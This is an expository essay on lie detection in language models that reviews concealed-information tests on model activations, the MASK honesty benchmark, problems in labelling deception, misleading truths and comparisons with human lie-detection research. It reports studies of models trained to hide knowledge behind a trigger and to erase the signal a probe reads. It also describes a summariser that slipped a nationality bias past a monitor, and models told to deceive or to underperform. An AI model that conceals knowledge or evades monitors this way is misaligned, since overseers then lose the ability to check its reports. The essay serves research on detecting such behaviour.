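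An insertion might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that such a general shift entirely explained the apparent detection of inserted concepts in its own experiments. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this by asking factual questions with obvious answers, and the insertion hardly changed the replies. But it changed the replies to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these replies changed more than the answers about inserted thoughts, so the effect may depend partly on how uncertain the model is.

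A general shift towards "yes" less easily explains how a model picks the right concept from a list. Still, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's objection that such results may show only that the inserted concept is still present, not that the model recognises it as an insertion. Similarly, a person can have a tune in their head without noticing that somebody put it there.

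Concealment is only one possible explanation for the drop in the last layers. Training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, or the question may be so unfamiliar that they answer "no" by default. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test these explanations. In Huan and colleagues' example, the final layer replaced "Canberra" with a template token because the template token came next. A prediction that disappears before the output is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of concealment.

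### A concealed information test for a model

This illustration uses invented names and numbers. A company suspects that a developer trained a model on a stolen document that gives the code name of an unreleased product, Heron. The model denies knowing the name. An examiner with access to the model's activations writes six sentences that begin "The product's code name is". One ends with the key item, Heron, and the others end with equivalent items: Bittern, Curlew, Plover, Godwit and Avocet. The examiner runs each sentence through the model and saves the activation vector at the end of the name. A probe fitted on facts that the model openly states converts each vector into a recognition score.

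Suppose that Heron scores 2.6 and the other names average 1.1, a difference of 1.5. The model may know the code name, or Heron may just be a more familiar word. The examiner therefore repeats the test on a comparison model that never learned the fact. If Heron scores 1.4 there and the other names average 1.0, the difference is 0.4, and the evidence of recognition is what remains:

D = (2.6 − 1.1) − (1.4 − 1.0) = 1.1.

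The best comparison would be a copy of the model trained on the same document with a different code name, because both models would then carry the same traces of fine-tuning. An outside examiner might have to use the version from before fine-tuning instead. The examiner would also reword the sentence in many ways to check that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, and ask about several details, since one high score could be a coincidence.

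In a human CIT, the examiner has to assume that an innocent person would find the alternatives equally striking, but the comparison model lets the examiner measure this. A positive result would still show only that the tested model had learned the name, perhaps from a news report. A model that answers openly should produce the same test result as one that hides the answer, so to establish concealment the examiner has to compare the test result with the model's answers.

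Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, ran a real test of this kind with multiple-choice questions. The correct answer served as the key item and the wrong answers as the alternatives. Dingeto first took questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything and calculated

w = average of (x<sub>correct</sub> − mean of x<sub>wrong</sub>),

where x is the vector at the last token of an option. For a new question, each option gets the score w·x, and the test takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

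Eight models then answered questions after being told to deceive. The test picked the correct option 70 to 87% of the time when the models knew the answer and 28 to 40% of the time when they didn't. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test also worked on models trained to do badly on purpose. It found the right answer 93% of the time for one that another research group had trained to reveal its knowledge only after a password.

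Dingeto also tested models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In Gemma-2-9b, the score fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The test can therefore help distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that can no longer produce it. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, since a little more training can sometimes bring it back.

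Finding the right option is easier than deciding whether a particular wrong answer involves concealed knowledge. To decide this, Dingeto compared the scores of the option the model recognised most strongly and the option it chose. In a model that Dingeto had trained to conceal, this separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.72 (a d of about 0.8). A detector that used only the model's outputs reached 0.65. On two models from other researchers, activations gave AUCs of 0.89 for the first and 0.85 for the second, while outputs alone gave 0.85 and 0.86.

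Reading a model's activations helped more when the model gave its wrong answers confidently. In one experiment with Gemma-2-9b, the output-based detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's confidence rose, while the activation-based detector's AUC stayed near 0.95.

Human examinees can spoil a CIT by making the alternatives meaningful to themselves. Dingeto did something similar with a model, training it to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present and to remove the difference between right and wrong options from the vectors that the test uses. The test then found the right option only 34% of the time, compared with 31% for questions whose answers the model didn't know. More complex probes that used several layers also failed. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly with the trigger but only 11% without it. Guessing would have given about 25%, so the model must still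 have been working out the correct answers somewhere in order to avoid them.

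## When a false model output counts as a lie

The model that Dingeto trained to avoid right answers must have computed them internally, but that doesn't settle whether it was lying. Researchers need to decide whether such outputs are lies before they can test a lie detector, because a test needs examples already sorted into lies and honest statements. A psychologist can tell a volunteer to lie and ask afterwards what the volunteer believed. Researchers can question a model too, but its answer may depend on the conversation in which they ask.

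Even in human studies, the labels that mark statements as true or deceptive are often unverified. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that judges from the wording whether a statement is deceptive. Only 12% of the reports used statements that the researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply, although people work true memories into their lies and false details into honest accounts. Predicted accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with these unchecked labels than with checkable ones, so the labelling method can affect how accurate a detector appears.

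### Measuring what a model believes

MASK, a widely used honesty test for language models, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,500 examples in which a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The researchers record a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

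Comparing a model's answer when asked neutrally with its answer under pressure separates lying from ignorance. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that says 9% both times is mistaken but honest, while one that says 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% under pressure has lied.

Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but they don't test for that intention. They tried to build it into the scenarios by choosing ones in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone. They also avoided obvious fiction and prompts that cite new evidence, which might change what the model believes.

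### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such precautions are not enough and that researchers still lack the examples they need. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they focus on strategic deception.

One scale of deception is adapted from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is the only clearly strategic deception of the three, because it depends on what the opponent will believe, and the player would act differently if the opponent had seen the cards.

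An observer can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. The same question applies to a language model described by Smith and colleagues. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically.

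The model may have planned to get the bias past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect a habit, because the training task was so narrow. One could test this by telling the model that nobody checks the summaries any more. If it was avoiding the monitor, it would no longer have a reason to leave nationality out, whereas a habit would probably continue unchanged. The test works only if the model believes what it is told.

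### Role-play and shifting beliefs

In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. If so, it wasn't lying, just as an actor playing Hamlet isn't lying when he says he is the Prince of Denmark.

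Most of the Google models they asked rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less likely to come up in real use than a set of prompts from actual users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but seldom for the real ones. A model might not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks, so these answers don't prove that it was pretending when it responded to the MASK prompts. The same doubt applies to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider trading test, which also gives the model a part to play.

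A model may also output something false to follow an instruction. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The explanation makes it unlikely that the model was trying to fool the user.

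Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity after a MASK scenario, and also worked when the instructions had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Gemini's claim in the first case may therefore have been an honest mistake, like George's about the weapons, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations.

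This is a problem for any method that identifies a model's belief in one conversation and assumes the model has the same belief in another. Researchers could question the model again in the second conversation, but a model that is keeping up a lie would lie again. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. But a language model's goals are uncertain as well as its beliefs, and in ordinary conversation its only action is to produce the text that might be a lie.

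MASK can also miss lies. In another scenario, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about a rodent problem but invents the reassurance that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK tests only the claim about whether the staff know, so it labels the answer honest. Smith and colleagues accept that such errors do less harm when MASK is used for its original purpose, comparing how often different models lie.

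Labelling errors can make a good detector look worse than a bad one. Suppose that a test has 100 answers labelled deceptive, of which 80 are lies and 20 are role-play, along with a set of honest answers. A perfect lie detector scores all the lies above the honest answers and gives the role-play the same range of scores as the honest answers. Its AUC is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

A detector that reacts to any false sentence, including an actor's lines, would get a perfect score of 1.

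### Looking for better labels

One remedy is to label outputs using the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning states a plan to mislead the user, labelling the output as deceptive is fairly safe. The labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separate deception a model planned by itself from deception it was told to carry out. If the evidence also fits an innocent explanation, the label is "none". This rule is sensible for making accusations, but the analysis then counts "none" as not deceptive, so lies the model never wrote about are grouped with the honest examples. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector that only recognises written mentions of deception would look excellent on such a test.

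Human readers often agree when they label model outputs for deception. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software tasks, two researchers read 50 responses to see whether the model had recognised that a task was impossible, or that its requirements conflicted, and still gave a misleading final answer. They agreed on 92% of the responses. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios for invention, omission and vagueness, but their agreement on the models' responses in education scenarios was only 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Deliberate vagueness was hard to distinguish from a teacher's simplification. Even perfect agreement would show only that the readers interpreted the text the same way, and they could all mistake role-play for deception.

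Another approach is to train a model to hold a particular belief and then deny it. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would solve the problem, but training directly changes a model's outputs, and researchers still have to check whether it also changed the model's beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of openly available models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cywiński and colleagues had trained a model to treat its user as a woman, but when Cooney and colleagues gave it new tasks, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

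They then trained 13 models of their own and kept only the conversations in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning. To test whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, they gave the models tasks where it mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery". The verb's ending in French depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and the model chose the feminine form. When asked directly, the model denied knowing the user's gender. On such tasks, the models that had a hidden belief about the user's gender and were based on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on that belief 78% of the time.

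Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. For the type of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the models. (Cooney and colleagues also found that the original probe's published code set the threshold differently from the method described. In their replication, correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73%.) A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, helped by the researchers' having selected lies that were visible there.

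Cooney and colleagues accept that this problem is circular. To prove that a model is lying, they have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects.

Researchers can also look for dishonesty that wasn't created for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese open models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often made false statements about these topics but occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. This doesn't show that a model believed the censored answer was false each time it gave it. The training may have produced a habit, as with the dog. Smith and colleagues see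 more promise in agents that act as well as talk, because an action can contradict a statement. However, real cases also have more possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without confirmed examples of strategic lies, and a developer would want evidence before delaying a product because of an alarm. They suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that model wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector has given it useful information. The researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector could otherwise succeed by learning which role usually lies.

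### True statements that mislead

Smith and colleagues also consider detecting known falsehoods instead of intention, as Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to do. They argue that such a detector would catch all strategic deception, because deceiving someone requires the ability to say something one believes is false. But Mary deceived John about her former boyfriend without saying anything false.

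In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives an example from a US court case. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held personal accounts.

Berger tested whether models could also deceive without lying. Three small open models answered 97 questions by choosing between an honest answer, a false one and a true but misleading one. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. Without the examples, Gemma chose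 it 50 times and Llama 34. The models only had to pick from a list, so the results don't show whether they could think of a misleading truth themselves.

Berger then trained truth probes, either on single statements or on statements that answered a question, and applied them to all the answer options. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
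|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading truths. Flagging the rest was a mistake for a truth probe, because these probes were given the statements without the questions. A true remark about African predators isn't misleading when nobody has asked about hippos.

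The probes trained on dialogues flagged more misleading truths and fewer honest answers. Berger suggests they may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may also have learned to flag unexpected answers, since both a lie and a remark about predators are odd replies to a question about a hippo's diet. A useful control would be an innocent reply from someone who had misheard the question.

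When Berger tested the probes, the models were processing prewritten answers without the instruction to mislead, so none of them was trying to deceive. The experiment shows that truth probes are poor at detecting misleading truths, but a model that chose to mislead might show other signs in its activations. Berger proposes looking for the model's representation of its listener's beliefs. A detector could then compare those beliefs with what the model itself takes to be true, and flag answers likely to widen the gap. It would have to identify both accurately, and it might also flag the kind of simplification a teacher uses.

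EEG experiments have separated deceptive intention from falsehood in people. In *A truth that's told with bad intent*, Carrión, Keenan and Sebanz recorded people's brain activity in a face-to-face game as they lied, told the truth honestly, or told the truth in order to deceive. Lies and deceptive truths produced the same medial frontal negativity (MFN), which suggests that this response depends on the intention to deceive rather than on saying something false. In 2018, Liyang Sai and colleagues also found that brain responses followed the intention to deceive, not the falsity of the statement.

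This counts against the usual view that the MFN reflects a conflict between a false answer and the true one, because a deceptive truth contains no false answer. But it doesn't show that the MFN marks an intention to deceive, since in the study of personal plans the MFN was larger after false answers that deceived nobody. Both results would make sense if the MFN reflected the effort of dealing with competing considerations. Someone who tells the truth in the hope of being disbelieved has to guess what the other player expects, and an honest player who fears being disbelieved may do the same.

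### What a detector of known falsehoods can do

A detector that ignores intention can still be very useful. A false report from a software agent misinforms its reader just as badly whether the agent planned the deception or produced it out of habit. Casademunt and colleagues found that asking a censored model to judge its own answers identified false ones nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well with less computation. Neither method requires an explanation of why the model censors.

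Such a detector can help with misleading truths if someone asks a follow-up question. If John asks Mary directly whether she saw Valentino last night, she has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning models like this after a test and checking whether their replies are known falsehoods. The questioner still has to think of the right question, which Mr Bronston's examiner failed to do.

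Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that detectors can help auditors find harmful behaviour when used alongside other tools, and a signal that only correlates with lying may be enough for this. The stronger hope is that detectors can support claims such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal". Cooney and colleagues consider the weaker hope plausible but the stronger one far out of reach for current methods.

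Outputs are easier to label if the definition of a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive, but researchers still need to know whether the model believes its statement is false. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, a good detector should not flag that claim as a lie. Researchers would also have to decide whether statements a model makes while playing a character count as false at all.

### Which definition each detector needs

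The right labels depend on what a detector is supposed to find.

| Detector | What it should flag | What researchers must establish to label a test case |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | A false statement, whoever made it | Whether the statement is true |
| Detector of known falsehoods | A statement the model believes is false | What the model believes in that conversation |
| Lie detector in the traditional sense | A statement the model believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it | The model's belief, and that it is not role-playing or openly following an instruction to say something false |
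| Detector of strategic deception | An output, true or false, that the model chooses because it will cause a false belief that serves a goal | The model's belief and goal, and whether it would act differently if the hearer's beliefs were different |
| Concealed information test | Recognition of a fact that the model's answers hide | That the model has the knowledge, and that its answers do not reveal it |

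The same probe may need different labels for different uses. A company that only wants to use the probe to choose which answers to review can test it on known falsehoods. If the company wants to treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a model is not scheming, it needs to test the probe on examples of strategic deception, including some in which every sentence is true.

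## Where the comparison between brains and language models holds and fails

The search for signs of lying in language models rests partly on an analogy. Lying seems to require something of a person's brain that honesty does not, so it may also require something extra of a network. For a detector built on this idea to work, five things have to be true of the speaker, human or machine:

1. The speaker represents the true answer while giving another.
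2. This leaves a trace that someone can record.
3. The trace is specific to lying.
4. A trace learned from easy cases also appears in the cases that matter.
5. The speaker cannot readily remove the trace.

The detector works only if all five premises are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). Evidence from people supports some of these premises and counts against others.

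### A true answer behind a false one

People who lie usually know the truth, and brain scans can sometimes reveal it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2014) used fMRI to classify whether a person was thinking "yes" or "no" before responding to a question. They trained their classifiers on trials in which people answered honestly, then tested them on trials in which people lied on cue. In three brain regions, the classifiers identified the concealed answer with median accuracies of 66%, 75% and 78.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

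Language models can also represent one answer while giving another. Dingeto's recognition test usually found the right option even when the model was instructed to deceive. A simpler probe in the same study scored 0.985, but only because it detected which answer the model was giving. When Dingeto checked whether the probe tracked the model's knowledge or its output, the probe's score fell to chance, while the recognition test's did not. The analogy with people makes the first premise plausible for models, but direct experiments like this one are better evidence.

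The analogy can also mislead by suggesting that a speaker has one stable set of beliefs. An actor playing Hamlet still knows his own address, and a CIT could presumably reveal this in the middle of the play. A model may have no second set of beliefs behind its character, as Smith and colleagues suspected when Gemini insisted that it was Qwen. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that context affects "truth directions", the directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. An examiner can therefore assume less about a model's beliefs than about a burglar's, since a burglar's beliefs about the break-in seldom change between interviews.

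### Recording, replaying and switching parts off

The second premise is much easier to satisfy in a model. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists reasons why these networks are easier to study than brains. For example, researchers can record every artificial neuron repeatedly and without noise, and laboratories can share copies of a network. The essay mentions a car-detecting neuron in an image-recognition network, which anyone with a copy of the network can look up by number. Researchers can't do the same with brains because no two people have the same neurons.

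For lie detection, being able to replay an input may matter even more than the lack of noise. A person's lie may change with repetition, but a researcher can stop a model just before it answers and continue from exactly that point twice, once with an honest answer and once with a false one. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this to calculate their contrast scores. But because the researcher chooses the answer, the false version may lack whatever would have led the model to lie on its own.

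Researchers can also test whether a signal affects what the model does, as Huan and colleagues did by switching off attention heads. Dingeto instead took the direction that marks the option a model recognises as correct and added it to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma-2-9b then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when Dingeto added random directions. Adding the direction associated with outputting the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition signal did not work simply by making that letter a more likely output.

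An examiner can measure a suspect's P300 response to a stolen ring but can't induce the same response to a bicycle and see whether his answer changes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends building tools to record from and stimulate large populations of neurons, so that neuroscientists can run more experiments that alter brain activity and test the effect.

Developers can also keep or train a comparison model. Dingeto's concealment detector learns its recognition direction from a copy of the model saved before it was trained to hide answers. To get an equivalent comparison in humans, an examiner would have to test a suspect before the crime.

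A researcher can misread even a perfect recording of a model's internal activity. In Gemma-3, a few of the numbers in each vector are far larger than the rest, and Dingeto's test at first found the right option only 38.9% of the time. After Dingeto rescaled the numbers, the test found it 73.5% of the time. Someone who had stopped at the first result might have concluded that the model knew very little.

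### Human markers without a counterpart

The polygraph and the original CIT measure bodily arousal, such as changes in pulse or sweating. A language model has no body to measure, though its text may describe fear and its activations may represent the idea of fear. This rules out one possible signal of lying, but also the polygraph's best-known source of false alarms, innocent people whose hearts race because they are afraid.

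A scalp wave has no known equivalent in a language model. The size of the P300 at the scalp depends on the position and orientation of the brain cells that produce it. The numbers in a model's vectors have no position in space. A programmer could shuffle their order throughout the model, rearrange the weights to match, and get the same answers.

A model might still respond to some of the things that evoke the wave, such as surprise. Researchers can calculate how unexpected a word is to a model from the probability the model gave it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites evidence that this measure predicts people's reading times, and that the predictions get better as models improve, although larger models trained on more data depart from this pattern. But a word can be unexpected without being familiar from a crime, so a test based on surprise would still need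 the matched alternatives used in a CIT.

Response time has no direct counterpart because a model spends an almost fixed amount of computation on each token. A standard model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, about two per parameter, whether the token completes a lie or a true statement. The time this takes depends mainly on the hardware and the length of the text. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that the time for a whole response was almost proportional to the number of tokens. Timing a response therefore provides little information beyond its token count.

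Token counts resemble human response times in one respect. According to MIT News, a team led by Evelina Fedorenko found that the problems people take longest to solve also need the most processing from reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports a correlation of 0.97 across seven kinds of task between people's response times and the length of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

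Critics objected that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, and that models sometimes write long reasoning for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* answers part of this criticism by reporting an experiment in which harder arithmetic problems produced more tokens than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. The match depends on how developers train a model. When smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.34, even though their reasoning kept its outward form.

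None of these tasks involved lying, so the match with response times does not make token counts any better at singling out lies.

### Specificity, transfer and countermeasures

The evidence from people weakens the premise that a trace is specific to lying. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* criticises studies for reverse inference, or treating activity in a brain region as evidence of a particular mental process. This inference is valid only if the region is active during no other process, and brain regions generally aren't so selective. Lee and colleagues' predictor also responded to selfish choices, and activation probes for language models have responded to fiction and role-play. Still, human research gives probe builders a useful list of innocent causes to test for, including effort, conflict, self-interest and rare instructions.

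A brain detector has to work on people it wasn't trained on, and the network trained on wearable EEG did little better than chance on them. Language model probes avoid this problem because copies of a model are identical, so a probe fitted to one copy will give the same scores on all of them. But the model's tasks vary far more than the questions in most laboratory studies of lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and that they fail when it has to calculate and store intermediate results. A probe that detects a false statement about a capital city might therefore miss a false profit figure that the model had to calculate from a company's accounts.

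Language models may also represent truth along more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that models use two dimensions, one of which depends on whether a statement is negated. This helps explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on statements containing "not". In a simplified version, each statement has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the words go together, as "robin" and "bird" do, and −1 if they don't. The two numbers always agree in plain statements, so a probe trained only on those may give them equal weight.

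| Statement | First number | Second number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A robin is a vehicle | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| A robin is not a bird | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A robin is not a vehicle | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The probe separates the first two statements perfectly but can't distinguish the last two. Training on both kinds of statement would fix this, but a researcher has to know about the problem first. Failures to transfer, in both brains and models, weaken the assumption that a trace learned on easy cases will appear in the cases that matter.

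The comparison also assumes that a speaker can't easily remove the trace, which looks doubtful. People have beaten P300 and fMRI tests with small movements and mental tricks. In one fMRI experiment, a classifier could tell from single trials whether people recognised a face when they answered truthfully, but it became unreliable when they tried to conceal what they remembered. Training can change the trace inside a model, so a detector that works on one version may fail on the next.

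### Looking for latent knowledge in human brains

A member of the AI safety community has proposed applying contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding truth in language models without labels, to high-resolution fMRI scans of people. A person might read each claim in two versions, one calling it true and the other calling it false. Researchers would then look for voxel weights that give the two versions opposite scores, and compare the result with what the person says they believe.

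The author argues that belief and knowledge are ideas about people, so a method meant to detect them should first work on people. Researchers usually have no independent way to check what a model believes, but they can ask a cooperative volunteer. They can also ask the volunteer to lie and see whether the signal remains. The author thinks developers should run such checks before relying on these methods to control powerful AI systems.

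The author's main reservation is that the method relies on sentences, while some beliefs may be hard to put into words. For example, patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected can sometimes act on information they can't report. The author also accepts that an advanced AI may not think like a person, and does not expect the experiment to settle how models represent truth.

No one appears to have published such an experiment. Yang and colleagues had already addressed part of the question about lying, but they trained their classifiers with labels. Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) also trained theirs with labels in *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*. Their volunteers, who did not have to lie, read statements about mathematics, geography, religion, ethics and their own lives, and pressed a key to indicate belief or disbelief. Classifiers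 trained separately for each person predicted the response from single EEG trials with average accuracies of 86 to 93%, depending on the algorithm. The researchers randomised which key meant belief, but if the assignment stayed the same throughout a person's session, the classifiers could have used signs of the coming finger movement.

Other studies have compared average brain activity during belief and disbelief. *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* found a stronger signal for belief in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, both for statements about God and for ordinary facts. This suggests that some of the signal doesn't depend on the topic. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* found a similar difference overall, but when the researchers analysed each kind of statement separately, the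 difference was significant only for statements about the participants themselves, not for those about someone close to them or a public figure.

A search without labels would also be hampered by the small number of scans. Suppose a person reads 90 claims in both versions, which makes 180 scans, about as many trials as in one of Douglas and colleagues' sessions. If each scan has 10,000 voxels, the probe has 10,000 weights but only 180 conditions to meet. For almost any such data, each of the 2<sup>90</sup> ways of sorting the claims into true and false will have some set of weights that fits it, so the consistency formula alone can't identify the right one. The same problem can arise with a language model, but researchers can easily add thousands more claims. With a person, they would have to reduce the number of voxels or spend many more hours scanning.

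People may not assess whether the claims they read are true. In *Validating the truth of propositions* (2013), readers showed signs of checking whether sentences were true only when another task had put them in an evaluative frame of mind. If researchers asked volunteers to judge every claim, the signal they found might reflect the act of judging rather than the belief itself.

A positive result would also be hard to compare with results from models. According to *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026), fMRI averages activity over space and time, which makes highly non-linear brain processes look roughly linear. A single truth direction in the scans could therefore be partly a product of this averaging. The experiment is still worth doing as a test of the method on speakers whose beliefs researchers can check. But success in people would not show that the direction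 the method finds in a language model is a belief, and failure might be due to noise.

### Borrowing markers, test designs and standards of evidence

How much the differences between brains and networks matter depends on what researchers borrow from human lie detection. If they borrow a marker, such as response time or the N400, they have to assume, usually on weak grounds, that whatever produces it in people also happens in a model.

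Borrowing a test design requires less similarity between brains and language models than borrowing a brain signal. Dingeto could keep the Concealed Information Test's comparison between a key item and its alternatives while replacing the P300 brain response with a score from the model's activations. The design also doesn't assume that any signal is specific to lying, because it needs only a sign of recognition.

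The same standards of evidence apply to lie detectors for people and for language models, whether or not brains and models are alike. Before relying on a detector, an examiner needs to know how often it wrongly flags honest speakers, whether it works on cases unlike those used to build it, and whether a speaker can beat it.

Some of the standards need adapting for language models, however. Psychologists count participants as well as answers because many answers from one person reveal little about anyone else, and the same applies to models. Dingeto's recognition test worked on all eight models instructed to deceive. Even if those eight were a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with the test failing on up to 31% of other models, since 0.69<sup>8</sup> is about 0.05. The uncertainty is greater than that because the eight came from only five model families.
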